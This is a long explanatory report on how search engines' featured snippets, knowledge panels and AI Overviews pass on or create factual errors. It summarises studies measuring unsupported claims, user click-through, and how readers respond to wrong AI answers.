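A bad page in a list of search results appears alongside about nine others, but a featured snippet puts a passage from one page above them all. In early 2017, journalists found several alarming examples. One snippet listed multiple US presidents as members of the Ku Klux Klan, for which there is no conclusive evidence. Others equated Republicans with Nazis or claimed that Barack Obama was planning a coup.

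A BBC journalist asked a Google Home speaker the Obama question, and it read the conspiracy theory aloud. On a screen, the first link below the snippet led to an article debunking the theory, but the speaker gave only one answer, as the BBC's *Google's fake news Snippets* describes.

Google later explained that it hadn't given enough weight to the authority of pages when answering "rare and fringe queries". In other words, the snippets came from data voids. The company gave its raters more detailed examples of hoaxes and other low-quality pages, and its systems may now withhold a snippet when they detect that the results are prone to such content. Deliberate manipulation seems to have played only a small part. Search Engine Land's *Google's "One True Answer" problem* attributes most of the bad snippets it reviewed to poor choices by Google's software.

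Google also cites a 2017 test by the marketing firm Stone Temple, which put the accuracy of snippets and similar boxes at 97.4%. Search Engine Land estimated at the time that Google handled over 5 billion queries a day and showed snippets for about 15% of them. If the 2.6% error rate had applied to all those snippets, Google would have shown nearly 20 million wrong ones a day. The true number could be very different, since the test questions may not have resembled ordinary searches.

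A search engine can mislead people by copying a passage exactly but leaving out surrounding words that its meaning depends on. In October 2021 a user searched Google for what to do after a seizure and got a list of things not to do, according to PhoneArena's *10-year old girl might have died had she followed Alexa's recommendation*. This can happen when a first-aid page puts "Do not" above a list that begins "hold the person down", and software copies the list without its heading. The result is dangerous advice, even though the original page was correct.

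In 2014, Search Engine Land reported that a Google snippet called Obama the king of the United States. Google then began using that article about the mistake as the snippet's source, and was still using it in March 2017.

A passage can also answer the wrong question. When people asked how the Romans told the time at night, Google showed a snippet about sundials, because its systems had found many pages about Roman timekeeping in general but too few about timekeeping at night for a confident match. The page the snippet came from did explain that the Romans used water clocks after dark, so a reader who clicked would have found the right answer. The wording of a question can also change the answer. People who asked whether reptiles are good pets got a different answer from those who asked whether they are bad pets, because each query matched a page that supported the view in its wording.

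One later snippet repeated a language model's mistake, stating that no African country's name begins with K, although Kenya's does. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures involving AI, the claim came from posts written with ChatGPT. A reader who followed the link would have found a real page but no human source for the claim.

### Knowledge panels

A knowledge panel is the box of facts that Google shows about a person, place or thing. Its facts come from the Knowledge Graph, which Google says holds over 500 billion facts about five billion subjects, gathered from hundreds of sources. Unlike a snippet, a panel can combine several sources, so it can contain an error that appears in none of them.

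In 2021 the software engineer Hristo Georgiev searched for his own name and found his photo above a description of a Bulgarian serial killer, according to The Next Web's *A Google algorithm misidentified a software engineer as a serial killer* (2021). The description came from Wikipedia. According to Futurism's *Googling Serial Killers*, the Wikipedia article had no photo of Georgiev, and he noted that hundreds of other people have the same name.

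To build a panel, software has to work out which mentions of a name refer to the same person. If it mistakes two people with the same name for one, it can combine one person's biography with the other's portrait, taken from a different page, and produce a false panel from accurate parts. Kelley (2019), in *The Google Feature Magnifying Disinformation*, found that the panel for Melissa Bell, a journalist who worked for Vox, showed photos of a CNN journalist with the same name.

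A search engine can mislead people about someone even when nobody else shares that person's name. Searches for the insult "self-hating Jew" brought up a photo of the comedian Sarah Silverman because a news article contained both the photo and the phrase. The article was probably about a politician who had used the insult against Silverman.

Readers sometimes take a correct Google panel to be about the wrong person. Martin John Bryant, a British technology consultant, shares a full name with the man who killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Australia. Google's panel described the killer accurately, but the consultant received abusive messages and feared losing work.

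These panels look much like hallucinations to a reader because they are confidently worded, specific and false. If a language model had written that Georgiev was a serial killer, the claim would meet both Maynez and colleagues' definition of hallucination and OpenAI's. But the pieces of a panel exist somewhere outside the search engine, so people can trace them. When a panel in 2018 listed "Nazism" as an ideology of the California Republican Party, Google could trace it to an edit on Wikipedia. A journalist traced the snippet about the Klan to a website that cited a fringe author and kkk.org. If a model had guessed a museum's opening year, nobody could trace the guess to a source in this way.

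Anyone can check the Wikipedia article about the killer and see that Georgiev's photo isn't there, but it is hard to trace the error further. Google has published little about how the Knowledge Graph works, and Futurism could not establish why Google's software had chosen the photo.

### Searching to check the news

Schools, charities and governments often advise people to search online when a news story looks doubtful. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments that tested this advice in the United States between late 2019 and late 2021. Each day the researchers picked popular new articles from mainstream and low-quality news sites. Professional fact-checkers rated each article, and the researchers used the most common verdict. Participants then judged whether the article's central claim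 was true, with or without encouragement to search first.

| Experiment | Comparison | Rise in the share who rated a false article true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate groups, within 48 hours of publication | 5.7 points |
| 2 | The same people before and after searching, within 48 hours | 7.1 points |
| 3 | The same people before and after searching, months later | 6.6 points |
| 4 | The same people before and after searching, articles on COVID-19 | 6.7 points |
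| 5 | Separate groups, with Google searches recorded | 10.7 points |

In the first experiment, belief rose by 19% of its starting level, which implies an increase from roughly 30% to 36%. In the second, 17.6% of the people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed to "false". The results of the first and fifth experiments can't be due to people seeing an article twice, which might by itself make it more believable, because those experiments compared separate groups.

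In the fifth experiment, participants installed a browser extension that recorded their top ten Google results. Of those who searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one link to an unreliable news site, compared with 15% of those who searched about a true one. The researchers took their reliability ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists score news sites. Searching raised belief in false articles among people who got at least a tenth of their links from unreliable sites, but made no measurable difference among those who saw only very reliable sites.

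The words people searched for strongly affected whether they saw unreliable sites. About 9% of searches were just the article's headline or web address, and 77% of those returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of the rest. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". No search that contained "famine" without "engineered" returned an unreliable site, but 63% of searches with both words did. People who copied the phrase from the article had no way to know that it led into a data void, where there is little reliable information to find.

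This is consistent with poor search results causing false belief but doesn't prove it, as Aslett and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't assign results at random, and people with weaker digital skills, who might also be easier to persuade, were more likely to paste a headline into the search engine.

Searching also raised belief in true articles, by 7.2 points in the first experiment and 15 in the fifth, though the effect was small or absent in some others. It was strongest for true stories from little-known or disreputable sites. The experiments show that finding similar stories tends to make a story more believable, whether or not it is true. They don't show that searching leaves people worse informed overall, especially since most people read far more true news than false.

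*COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports the opposite effect. Its 104 participants found misleading videos less credible after searching the internet. They had already rated the videos low, and the study is much smaller, but it suggests that the result may depend on the material and on who is searching. When Aslett and colleagues exclude the articles that fact-checkers disagreed about, their effect keeps its direction but is no longer statistically significant in two of the first four experiments.

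### What a list of links leaves the reader

A list of links still gives readers a way to check it, since each entry names a site and many have a date. In *Investigating the Effects of Google's Search Engine Result Page*, participants looked up three news sites on Google and used the results page to judge how far to trust them. They found knowledge panels useful for this, which is reasonable if the panel is about the right organisation.

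Readers can also see when sources disagree, as with the clock museum's hours or the rebuttal just below the snippet about Obama's supposed coup. Disagreement can stay visible even when Google provides written answers. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that the overview and the snippet were inconsistent in 33% of the cases where both appeared.

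Readers still have to judge the results themselves, and many don't open a page at all. According to figures that Kelley cites, 62% of mobile searches in June 2019 ended without a click. Some of those people had presumably found what they needed in the extracts, but extracts can also mislead, as when one cuts off the last four words of a headline. Judging is also hard for people who do open the pages. The professional fact-checkers in Aslett and colleagues' experiments could open any page they liked, but their agreement with one another was only 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

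## What happens to errors when a model summarises search results?

If Google answers the question about the Wexcombe Clock Museum with an AI Overview, the traveller reads a few sentences instead of several pages that disagree. Any error in those sentences comes either from a page Google fetched, such as the old travel page, or from the summarising itself, as when the software gives Wexcombe the hours of a museum in another town.

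To produce an AI Overview, the software has to turn the question into searches, fetch pages, choose passages, combine them, write the prose and attach links. Google doesn't publish the details, and a single model may do several of these jobs at once.

### Turning the question into searches

Query fan-out might turn the traveller's question into searches for "Wexcombe Clock Museum opening hours" and "clock museum open Mondays". The second search omits the town's name, so it can bring in the website of the similarly named museum. If it does, the model's input will include information about the wrong museum before it has written anything, which could lead to a false answer.

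For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent 11,500 queries to Google in December 2025. When they repeated a query or slightly changed its wording, the sources of the AI Overviews changed more than the ordinary results did. Xu and colleagues compared Overviews for the same trending query on different days. Only 0.06% of the pairs had identical text, and only 0.24% cited an identical set of pages. Some of that variation occurs because news on trending subjects changes quickly. Still, a traveller who asks again the next day to check the answer may well get a summary of different pages.

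### Fetching pages

Most passed-on errors enter with the fetched pages, so a lot depends on which sites Google chooses.

Xu and colleagues measured the quality of the cited sites with a credibility score from 0 to 1, which other researchers had built from expert and public ratings. Reuters scores 1.000 on this scale and Facebook 0.407. The sites Overviews cited averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for all links on the first page of results. Much of the gap comes from platforms such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, which supplied half the first-page links but only 14.2% of the Overviews' citations.

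But few people read the whole first page. When Xu and colleagues compared Overviews with only the top three links for the same query, the links scored slightly higher for credibility, at 0.753 to 0.736. The first link alone scored 0.777 to the Overviews' 0.740. A searcher who opens only the top results therefore finds sites at least as credible as the ones an Overview cites. These differences are small, and the scores cover only 60% of the cited pages and 49% of the first-page links. On one alternative measure of credibility, Overviews and first-page results did not differ significantly.

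Grossman and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion. They found that Overviews were less likely than ordinary results to draw on government and educational sites, and that they relied on less credible sources for sensitive subjects such as politics. The two studies used very different queries, which may explain the disagreement. More than half of the Overviews Xu and colleagues collected were about sports or entertainment.

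The fetched page may also have been written by a language model. *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* (Kakimov, Tan and colleagues, 2026) examines searches on subjects where bad information can damage someone's health or finances. Google's AI Overviews cited AI-generated pages more often than human-written ones, even when the pages ranked equally high. If a chatbot invents a museum's opening year and somebody publishes it, an Overview that repeats the year passes on a different model's error.

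People also put falsehoods online deliberately. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the FBI accuses two men of defrauding at least 26 women of about $1.3 million. One of the men falsely claimed to play for the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team. Some of the women became suspicious and looked him up online. According to a court document, search engines and AI occasionally identified him as a 49ers player, and at least one AI Overview described him as a wide receiver for the team.

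The claim about the man's career was already on the web, and he had made it himself, so Google's model didn't invent it. The Overview turned his claim into a statement of fact. A list of links could also have led the women to the claim, but they would have had a chance to notice that he was its source.

### Choosing and combining passages

A fetched page may be too long to use in full, so the software picks out the parts that seem relevant. Suppose a museum's website says that it opens on Mondays for school groups only. If the software cuts the passage off after "opens on Mondays", the model may wrongly answer that the museum is open to everyone that day, even though the page is correct.

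Hu and colleagues found such cuts in the text that Google highlights within its answers. Pregnant women are advised to avoid brie, but in one answer about whether it is unsafe during pregnancy, Google highlighted a description of soft cheeses with a white coating and did not highlight the words "should avoid" just before it. The highlight missed the most relevant part of the answer in 4.5% of Overviews and 10.5% of featured snippets.

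When a model combines passages from several pages, it can confuse two things with similar names. The pages may also contradict each other. For example, the travel page and the official website give different hours for the clock museum, and a one-sentence answer has to use one or the other. If the model uses the travel page's hours, which are wrong, the mistake is a passed-on error. The summary also hides the disagreement between the pages, which the traveller would have seen in a list of links.

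Xu and colleagues report an Overview that described the film *Good Grief* as Dan Levy's 2024 directorial debut. One of its sources, from Netflix, dated the film to 2024, but another, from The Hollywood Reporter, dated it to 2023. The Overview didn't mention the 2023 date.

Reporting both sides isn't always better, because one side may have no evidence behind it. Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam (2026), of the Australian research centre ADM+S, examined this problem in *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, using two topics. Believers in "chemtrails" think the trails behind aircraft are part of a secret programme to modify the weather. The "15-minute city" is an ordinary planning idea, in which people live close to shops and services, but conspiracy theorists describe it as a plot to monitor and control residents. The researchers collected Google results for a week in January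 2026. Some searches used neutral terms, and others used believers' vocabulary, such as "15 minute city segregation".

Searches using the believers' vocabulary produced notably different summaries. Most still rejected the conspiracy theory, though often with little more than the word "misinformation". On 15-minute cities, however, 12.5% of the Overviews presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. One described critics as concerned about "blurring the lines between convenience and surveillance". Critics do say this, so checking each claim against its source might not reveal the fault, which is the weight the summary gives the claim.

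Answers about chemtrails were better, perhaps because the theory has been around since the 1990s and far more material debunks it. Google had also demoted bad results on the subject after researchers complained in 2015. Even the ordinary search results in the new study included YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories. A Google spokesperson told the news site The Conversation that Overviews, like traditional search, aim to "match content from the web to the words in your query". That reasonably describes a search engine, but it also explains how a loaded question can get an answer that shares its assumptions.

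Hu and colleagues found no such effect when they asked 118 questions about pregnancy and baby care, each in a neutral form, with the word "safe" and with the word "unsafe". The slant of the question had no statistically significant relationship with the slant of the Overview, but the result was fairly close to significance (p = 0.08), so a larger test might find a small effect. Wording may also matter less where doctors broadly agree and many pages repeat their advice.

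### Writing the sentences and attaching links

A model can have the right passages and still introduce an error when it summarises them. One common error is dropping a date. If the travel page reads "Open Mondays (checked June 2025)" and the Overview leaves out the date in brackets, it presents information from June 2025 as current.

In a similar example from Xu and colleagues' paper, an Overview predicted that the 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m., but the cited page that gave this time was about the 2025 ceremony. The researchers counted the claim as loosely supported because another source gave the show's usual length as about three and a half hours.

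Rewording a source can also change its meaning. One Overview described Artemis II, NASA's crewed Moon mission, as orbiting the Moon, but the cited page explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

In other cases the model adds something that none of the pages contain. An Overview about the Coachella music festival named AXS as a place to buy tickets, though none of its sources mentioned AXS. The model may have learned this from its training text. The clock museum's café could get into a summary in the same way. Either detail could be true.

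The links can also be wrong. If an Overview links its mention of the café to the museum's home page, but that page doesn't mention one, the link falsely suggests that the page supports the claim.

### How many claims the cited pages support

Xu and colleagues made the most detailed count of such cases. Their 55,393 trending queries produced 7,583 AI Overviews. They used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split the Overviews into atomic claims and compare each claim with the text of the cited pages. They could do this for 7,491 Overviews, which contained 98,020 claims. The table gives the results, with invented examples about the clock museum.

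| Label | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.6% | "It is closed on Mondays." The museum's website gives the same information. |
| Vague | 4.4% | "It closes at 5 p.m." The only cited page mentions late afternoon. |
| Ambiguous | 1.4% | "It is open on Mondays." The travel page agrees and the museum's website disagrees. |
| Incorrect | 2.7% | "It is closed on Sundays." The museum's website lists Sunday opening. |
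| Omitted | 7.0% | "It has a café." No cited page mentions one. |

The researchers count the last three labels as unsupported, and together these cover 11.0% of all claims. An Overview typically contains about a dozen claims, so even a low rate affects many Overviews. Only 41.9% of the Overviews had support for every claim. In 205 Overviews, or 2.7%, fewer than half of the claims had support.

The 11% is not an error rate, because many of the omitted claims may be true, like the one about the café. The incorrect claims are better evidence of errors created by the model, because a page that Google cited contradicts them. There were 2,609 incorrect claims, or roughly one for every three Overviews.

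The supported 89% can include any number of errors passed on from the sources. For example, outdated hours taken from the travel page get the label "clear" if no other cited page contradicts them.

Grok's verdicts seem reliable. Two people rechecked 100 of them and, after settling their own disagreements, agreed with 98. But Grok missed about 17% of the facts when splitting the text of a sample of 100 Overviews. Nobody knows whether the missed facts had more or less support than the rest.

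A more serious limitation is that the researchers didn't collect the text of social media posts and videos. About 60% of the claims labelled incorrect or omitted came from Overviews that cited at least one such page. If the missing pages supported all of those claims, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. That assumption is very generous, because another cited page would still contradict each claim labelled "incorrect", and a video that agreed with the claim would only change its label to "ambiguous". If the missing pages supported only the omitted claims, the unsupported share would be about 6.7%.

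Live information caused a different problem in the climate category, where only 48.2% of claims had support, mostly because of queries such as "weather today". Google takes temperatures and wind speeds from a live feed. The researchers downloaded the cited weather pages later, often by hours or days, when the numbers had changed, so an accurate forecast could look like a fabrication. Only 128 of the Overviews were in this category, so it probably adds no more than about a percentage point to the total.

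Support was highest for health (94.8%) and politics (93.7%). Xu and colleagues suggest that Google may apply stricter requirements to subjects where mistakes do more harm.

The paper also reports that how well sources support an Overview's claims is largely independent of the sources' quality. If that is right, Google can't solve the problem by citing better sites, because the model adds unsupported claims to good material as well as bad. But the paper gives no statistic for this finding, and its averages for whole subjects suggest that support and source quality are related. The five subjects with the most support all had sources of above-average credibility, while jobs, technology and shopping had some of the least support and sources of below-average credibility. The finding may still be correct, since averages like these can hide what happens within individual Overviews, but it needs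 a published figure to support it.

### Why Oumi found three times as many unsupported claims

Oumi's test of AI Overviews in February 2026 found that 33% of claims lacked support. Xu and colleagues began collecting AI Overviews only a month later, but their figure and Oumi's can both be right because the searches were different. Oumi used difficult questions about obscure facts, for which there may be few good pages. Xu and colleagues used trending searches, which are often about last night's match or a new film, and dozens of news sites cover those in similar words.

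The two teams also checked different text. Oumi compared claims with the passages that Google linked to, while Xu and colleagues used the full text of every cited page they could collect, which gave each claim more chances of support. Both methods are reasonable, since the linked passages are closer to what a reader sees after clicking a link, and the full pages are closer to what the model may have had available.

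The two studies found surprisingly similar shares of fully supported summaries. In Oumi's February round, 44% of the Overviews with a correct answer were fully supported, compared with 41.9% of all Overviews in the larger study. The studies therefore differ mostly in how much of each faulty summary lacked support. Length could explain this, since one unsupported claim makes up a third of a three-claim summary but only a twelfth of a twelve-claim summary.

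### When an Overview and a featured snippet disagree

Google sometimes shows an AI Overview and a featured snippet on the same page, so researchers can compare text that a model wrote with text that Google copied. Hu and colleagues searched for 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care in April 2025, and 322 of them returned both. About a third of these pairs were inconsistent. When they compared only the highlighted words, as a hurried reader might, the share rose to 40.7%.

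Direct contradictions were rare, at 1.8% of the pairs. When the question was whether lunch meat is safe during pregnancy, the Overview described it as generally safe and recommended heating it, while the snippet described deli meat as unsafe. For feta cheese, the Overview gave a warning, while the snippet listed feta as safe. The danger comes from feta made with unpasteurised milk, which can carry listeria, a bacterium that can cause a miscarriage. Both answers could be correct if each stated which kind of feta it meant.

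Different numbers were much more common, at 18.7% of all pairs and 57.4% of those for questions beginning with "when". Some of these mismatches were mild. For example, one answer suggested starting babies on cereal at around six months, and the other listed cereal among the foods a child can eat by seven or eight months, so parents could follow both. The remaining 11.8% mostly differed in conditions or in the seriousness of a risk.

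Both formats left out conditions. The Overview on ice cream specified pasteurised milk and no raw eggs, while the snippet treated ice cream as just another sugary treat. The snippet on pacifiers advised waiting until breastfed babies are three or four weeks old, but the quoted part of the Overview left this out and described pacifiers as generally safe for sleep. Only 11% of Overviews and 7% of snippets suggested consulting a health professional, though nobody has established how many of these questions call for that advice.

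The comparison can't show which format is more accurate, because the researchers didn't check the answers against medical guidance.

Hu and colleagues also found 157 Overviews that Google had generated but hidden from users, leaving the text in the code of the results page. Where the page also had a snippet, only 31% of the hidden Overviews were consistent with it, compared with 67% of the visible ones, and 16% of the hidden ones had little relevance to the question. Google's last check before publication therefore seems to remove some of the worst summaries.

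### Answers about the news

Chatbots that search the web go through much the same steps. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) with the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news.

The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. According to the EBU (2025), 31% had serious problems with sources, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had major problems with accuracy. The accuracy figure includes both invented details and outdated information, so it combines errors the model made with errors it may have repeated from the search results.

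Bad sourcing was largely a problem with Gemini, which had a rate of 72% in the full EBU and BBC report, compared with less than 25% for each of the other assistants. If all four gave roughly equal numbers of answers, the other three averaged about 17%. Some answers attributed a false claim to a broadcaster that had never made it. This kind of created error is particularly damaging because it harms the broadcaster as well as the reader.

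The answers had improved since a BBC study in February 2025. ASIS, an association for security professionals, reports that the share with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. The 37% figure presumably covers only the part of the new study that is comparable with the old one, because the new study's overall rate was 45%.

Broadcasters compete with these assistants for an audience, so they aren't neutral judges, but they are well placed to know what their own reports contain. The assistants have also changed considerably since 2025. After the study, the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a page from DW, a German broadcaster that took part.

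### What web search adds to a model

Unlike these studies, *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models with and without search. It tested two models on difficult questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Each conversation had three questions, and the models had to cite a source for their factual claims.

Outside programming, the judging software opened the cited sources and checked whether each one existed as described and supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but added that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. According to the paper, the test's questions must have answers that don't change over time. For programming, the software looked for packages and functions that don't exist.

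| Model | Average hallucination rate, all subjects | Wrong or nonexistent source, research questions | Source doesn't support the claim, research questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 without search | 53.8% | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with search | 38.2% | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 without search | 60.0% | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2% | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search helped both GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 a lot, but it was better at giving them real sources than at making their claims match those sources. With search, GPT-5.2 cited a wrong or nonexistent source for only 6.4% of its claims about research, yet more than half of its claims were still not supported by the source it cited. Search slightly raised the error rate in two cases, from 33.5% to 35.6% for GPT-5.2 on legal questions and from 25.7% to 29.0% for Opus 4.5 on programming.

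These errors occur partly because a model can find a research paper without reading it. Many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. They probably saw a title and a summary, then filled in the details from memory or by guessing. Fan and colleagues note that Claude cited more encyclopedia pages and GPT cited more research papers, which may be why Claude's claims matched their sources more often.

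These rates are much higher than anyone should expect from everyday questions. Fan and colleagues deliberately chose specialised subjects, and both models date from late 2025. The judging software also made mistakes. It agreed with human judges 87.9% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, while two humans agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

Outside programming, hallucinations became more common as the conversations went on. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer turned up again later. A model's input for each answer includes everything it has already written in the conversation, so it can repeat its own earlier errors just as it can repeat errors from a web page.

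## Do readers notice the errors?

A wrong statement on a results page misleads only the readers who believe it. To catch the error, a reader has to doubt the claim, open a source, and find the passage that supports or contradicts it.

### What it takes to check a claim

Suppose an AI Overview tells the traveller that the Wexcombe Clock Museum is open on Mondays and has a café, and links to three pages. The Monday hours are fairly easy to check because they come from the old travel page. The traveller can open it, find the line about Mondays, and see that it is more than a year old and that the museum didn't write it.

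Checking the café takes longer, because the traveller has to read all three pages to find that none of them mentions it. Searching for the word "café" isn't enough, because a page might call it a tearoom. Even after reading everything, the traveller won't know whether the café exists.

People also need a reason to start checking, such as two search extracts that give different opening hours. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) say one advantage of ordinary search is that separate results let people see whether sources agree. A single fluent sentence doesn't give people a reason to check, and neither does a long answer, which tended to reassure readers in Steyvers and colleagues' study.

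### How often people open the sources

In March 2025, 900 US adults let Pew Research Center record their web browsing. About 18% of their 68,879 different Google searches produced an AI summary. According to Pew's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published that July, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

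The 1% figure is probably slightly low, because Pew looked for clicks on only the first three sources in each summary. Pew also collected the results pages in April, so some people may have seen a different page from the one it analysed. Even with both problems, clicks on the sources are probably rare.

The summaries may not have caused the difference, since Google shows them mainly for long queries and questions, which people may treat differently anyway. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, allowing for the form of the query and each person's habits. The differences remained, though the researchers don't claim to have shown a cause. The association between summaries and ending the session was much weaker for queries phrased as questions. Perhaps many people with a simple question leave once the results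 page has answered it, whether or not the answer came from an AI summary.

People don't check much on ordinary results pages either. In Pew's data, 85% of visits to pages without a summary led to no click on a result. As many as 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click through to a public website, according to an analysis by the marketing research firm SparkToro, reported in UCLA Anderson Review.

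### An experiment that hid AI Overviews

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested cause and effect with an experiment. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States to use a Chrome extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The first group used Google as usual. For the second, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the third group to AI Mode, a version of Google search that works like a chatbot.

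In the April draft of the paper, searches that triggered an Overview led to an average of 0.61 clicks on outside websites when the extension hid the Overview and 0.38 when it didn't. The share of searches with no such click was 54% without the Overview and 72% with it. In their June revision, Agarwal and Sen put the fall in clicks at 39.8% and the rise in searches without a click at 34.5%. The two groups behaved alike on searches that didn't trigger an Overview, which is good evidence that the Overviews caused the difference. Almost all the effect came from Overviews at the very top of the page.

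Hiding the Overviews didn't measurably change how satisfied people were with Google or how easy they found it to get information. Over 95% of people in both groups either noticed no change to their search pages or weren't sure. Agarwal and Sen conclude that Overviews take visitors away from publishers without improving the search experience. The AI Mode group was less satisfied, but so many of its members dropped out or got around the extension that its results are hard to interpret.

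However, satisfaction doesn't measure accuracy. A traveller who reads the wrong opening hours is satisfied with the answer until they arrive and find the place closed. For the same reason, the survey can't rule out that Overviews leave people better informed.

People also click for reasons other than checking an answer, such as buying something or reading more. Many who don't click already have what they came for, and search companies call these cases "good abandonment". *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes a change to a search engine's ranking that worsened an older, click-based measure of success, while estimated good abandonment rose.

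According to the marketing news site PPC Land, Google maintains that the remaining clicks are better because people who arrive from its AI results spend more time on the sites they visit. Agarwal and Sen found no difference between their groups in the time people spent on the pages they opened, so there is no sign that people made up for fewer clicks by reading more carefully.

### What people do with a wrong answer

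Researchers have run experiments in which they knew the right answer, because browsing records can't show whether a reader believed an error. In spring 2023, Spatharioti and colleagues asked 90 people to choose the better of two cars for a delivery business, five times. The better car had more cargo space relative to its length. Some participants used a search tool that returned links, and others used one in which the language model GPT-3.5 wrote the answer without citing sources.

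Participants with the language model took an average of 1.6 minutes per choice, about half the 3.4 minutes taken by those with links. They were right on 95% of the first four choices, compared with 92% for those with links, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They also enjoyed the experience much more.

The researchers designed the last choice to draw an error from the model, which tended to give a Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of down. Only 47% of the people using the model chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using links.

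Of the 51 people using the model, 27 received a wrong answer, and all 27 made the wrong choice. None of them asked again about either car after reading the error. The other 24 chose correctly because the way they phrased their questions happened to get correct figures. At the end, people in both groups rated their tool about equally reliable.

The model gave participants no sources to open. Google's AI Overviews include links, so a test with links is more relevant to them. In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) gave 261 people a medical question, such as whether traction helps lower back pain, and let them search however they liked. One group saw ten links. Another saw ten links below an AI overview, which the researchers had instructed to give the wrong answer. A third group had the same wrong overview and a chatbot that coached them in judging sources.

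| | Ten links | Links and wrong overview | Links, wrong overview and coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Opened at least one result | 85.2% | 64.2% | 42.4% |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 5.33 | 5.27 | 5.08 |

The incorrect overview clearly lowered accuracy without making people noticeably less confident. The coach's effect was uncertain. People talked to it for about three minutes on average and then opened fewer results. Many asked it for the answer.

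Across all the groups, 62% of the people who opened a result answered correctly, compared with 40% of those who didn't. That gap overstates the benefit of opening a result, because the people with no wrong overview to mislead them were also the most likely to open a result. More careful people may also be more likely both to open a result and to answer correctly.

*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Participants answered questions about videos with an AI assistant, and in the last round the researchers secretly replaced it with one that gave deceptive answers. Accuracy fell to around 20% among people who hadn't watched the relevant part of the video, but their confidence didn't. Those who had watched it scored only 5 to 9 percentage points lower than people with no assistant. Participants chose whether to watch, but the difference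 is so large that seeing the source very probably helped.

In all three experiments, the researchers made sure the answer was wrong, so the results show how people respond to an error but not how often they encounter one.

### Warnings, links and passages

Spatharioti and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 120 people, to see whether a warning would help. Everyone used the language model GPT-3, but some saw coloured highlighting on the measurements in its answers. A number was red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. One version also marked the more probable numbers in green.

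On the choice designed to go wrong, 26% of people who saw no highlighting were right, compared with 53% of those who saw only red highlighting and 58% of those who saw both colours. Many people who saw red highlighting asked a further question, but people without highlighting rarely did, even when their answer was wrong.

This is an impressive result for such a simple change, but the test suited the method. The researchers set up the last task so that the errors would usually have low probabilities and a second question would get the right figures. Highlighting wouldn't flag the high-certainty errors that Simhi and colleagues found, and a green mark might make them more convincing. A real chatbot may also repeat its mistake when asked again.

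In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), Li and Aral showed 4,927 US adults text from Google's AI Overviews on subjects such as gun control and vaccines, presenting it to some of them as ordinary search results. On average, participants trusted the text less when they believed AI had written it. Adding references raised their trust by about the same amount whether the links were valid, broken or invented. A link can therefore reassure people who never open it, although participants who saw links also clicked more and spent longer on the results.

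In the same experiment, highlighting lowered trust even when it marked some passages as high-confidence. This doesn't contradict the car experiment, because Li and Aral measured how much people trusted the text, not whether they could tell right answers from wrong ones. Lower trust is useful only if people become less trusting mainly of the wrong answers.

Making sources quicker to check may be more promising. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people looked for known errors in AI-generated answers. Some had the full source document, some had a tool that found relevant passages in it, and some had a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People with the passages worked faster than those with the full document and were about as accurate. People with the explanations were also fast, but they relied on them too much and made more mistakes. A link to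 the right sentence would save the traveller some reading, but it can't help with a café that no page mentions.

### Summaries that change opinions

A summary can also influence readers on questions with no single right answer. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), Xu, Dash and colleagues, a different team from the one that measured AI Overviews, showed 2,004 people mock results pages on four debated health issues. Some pages had no AI summary. The rest had one at the top or in the middle of the page that emphasised either benefits or harms.

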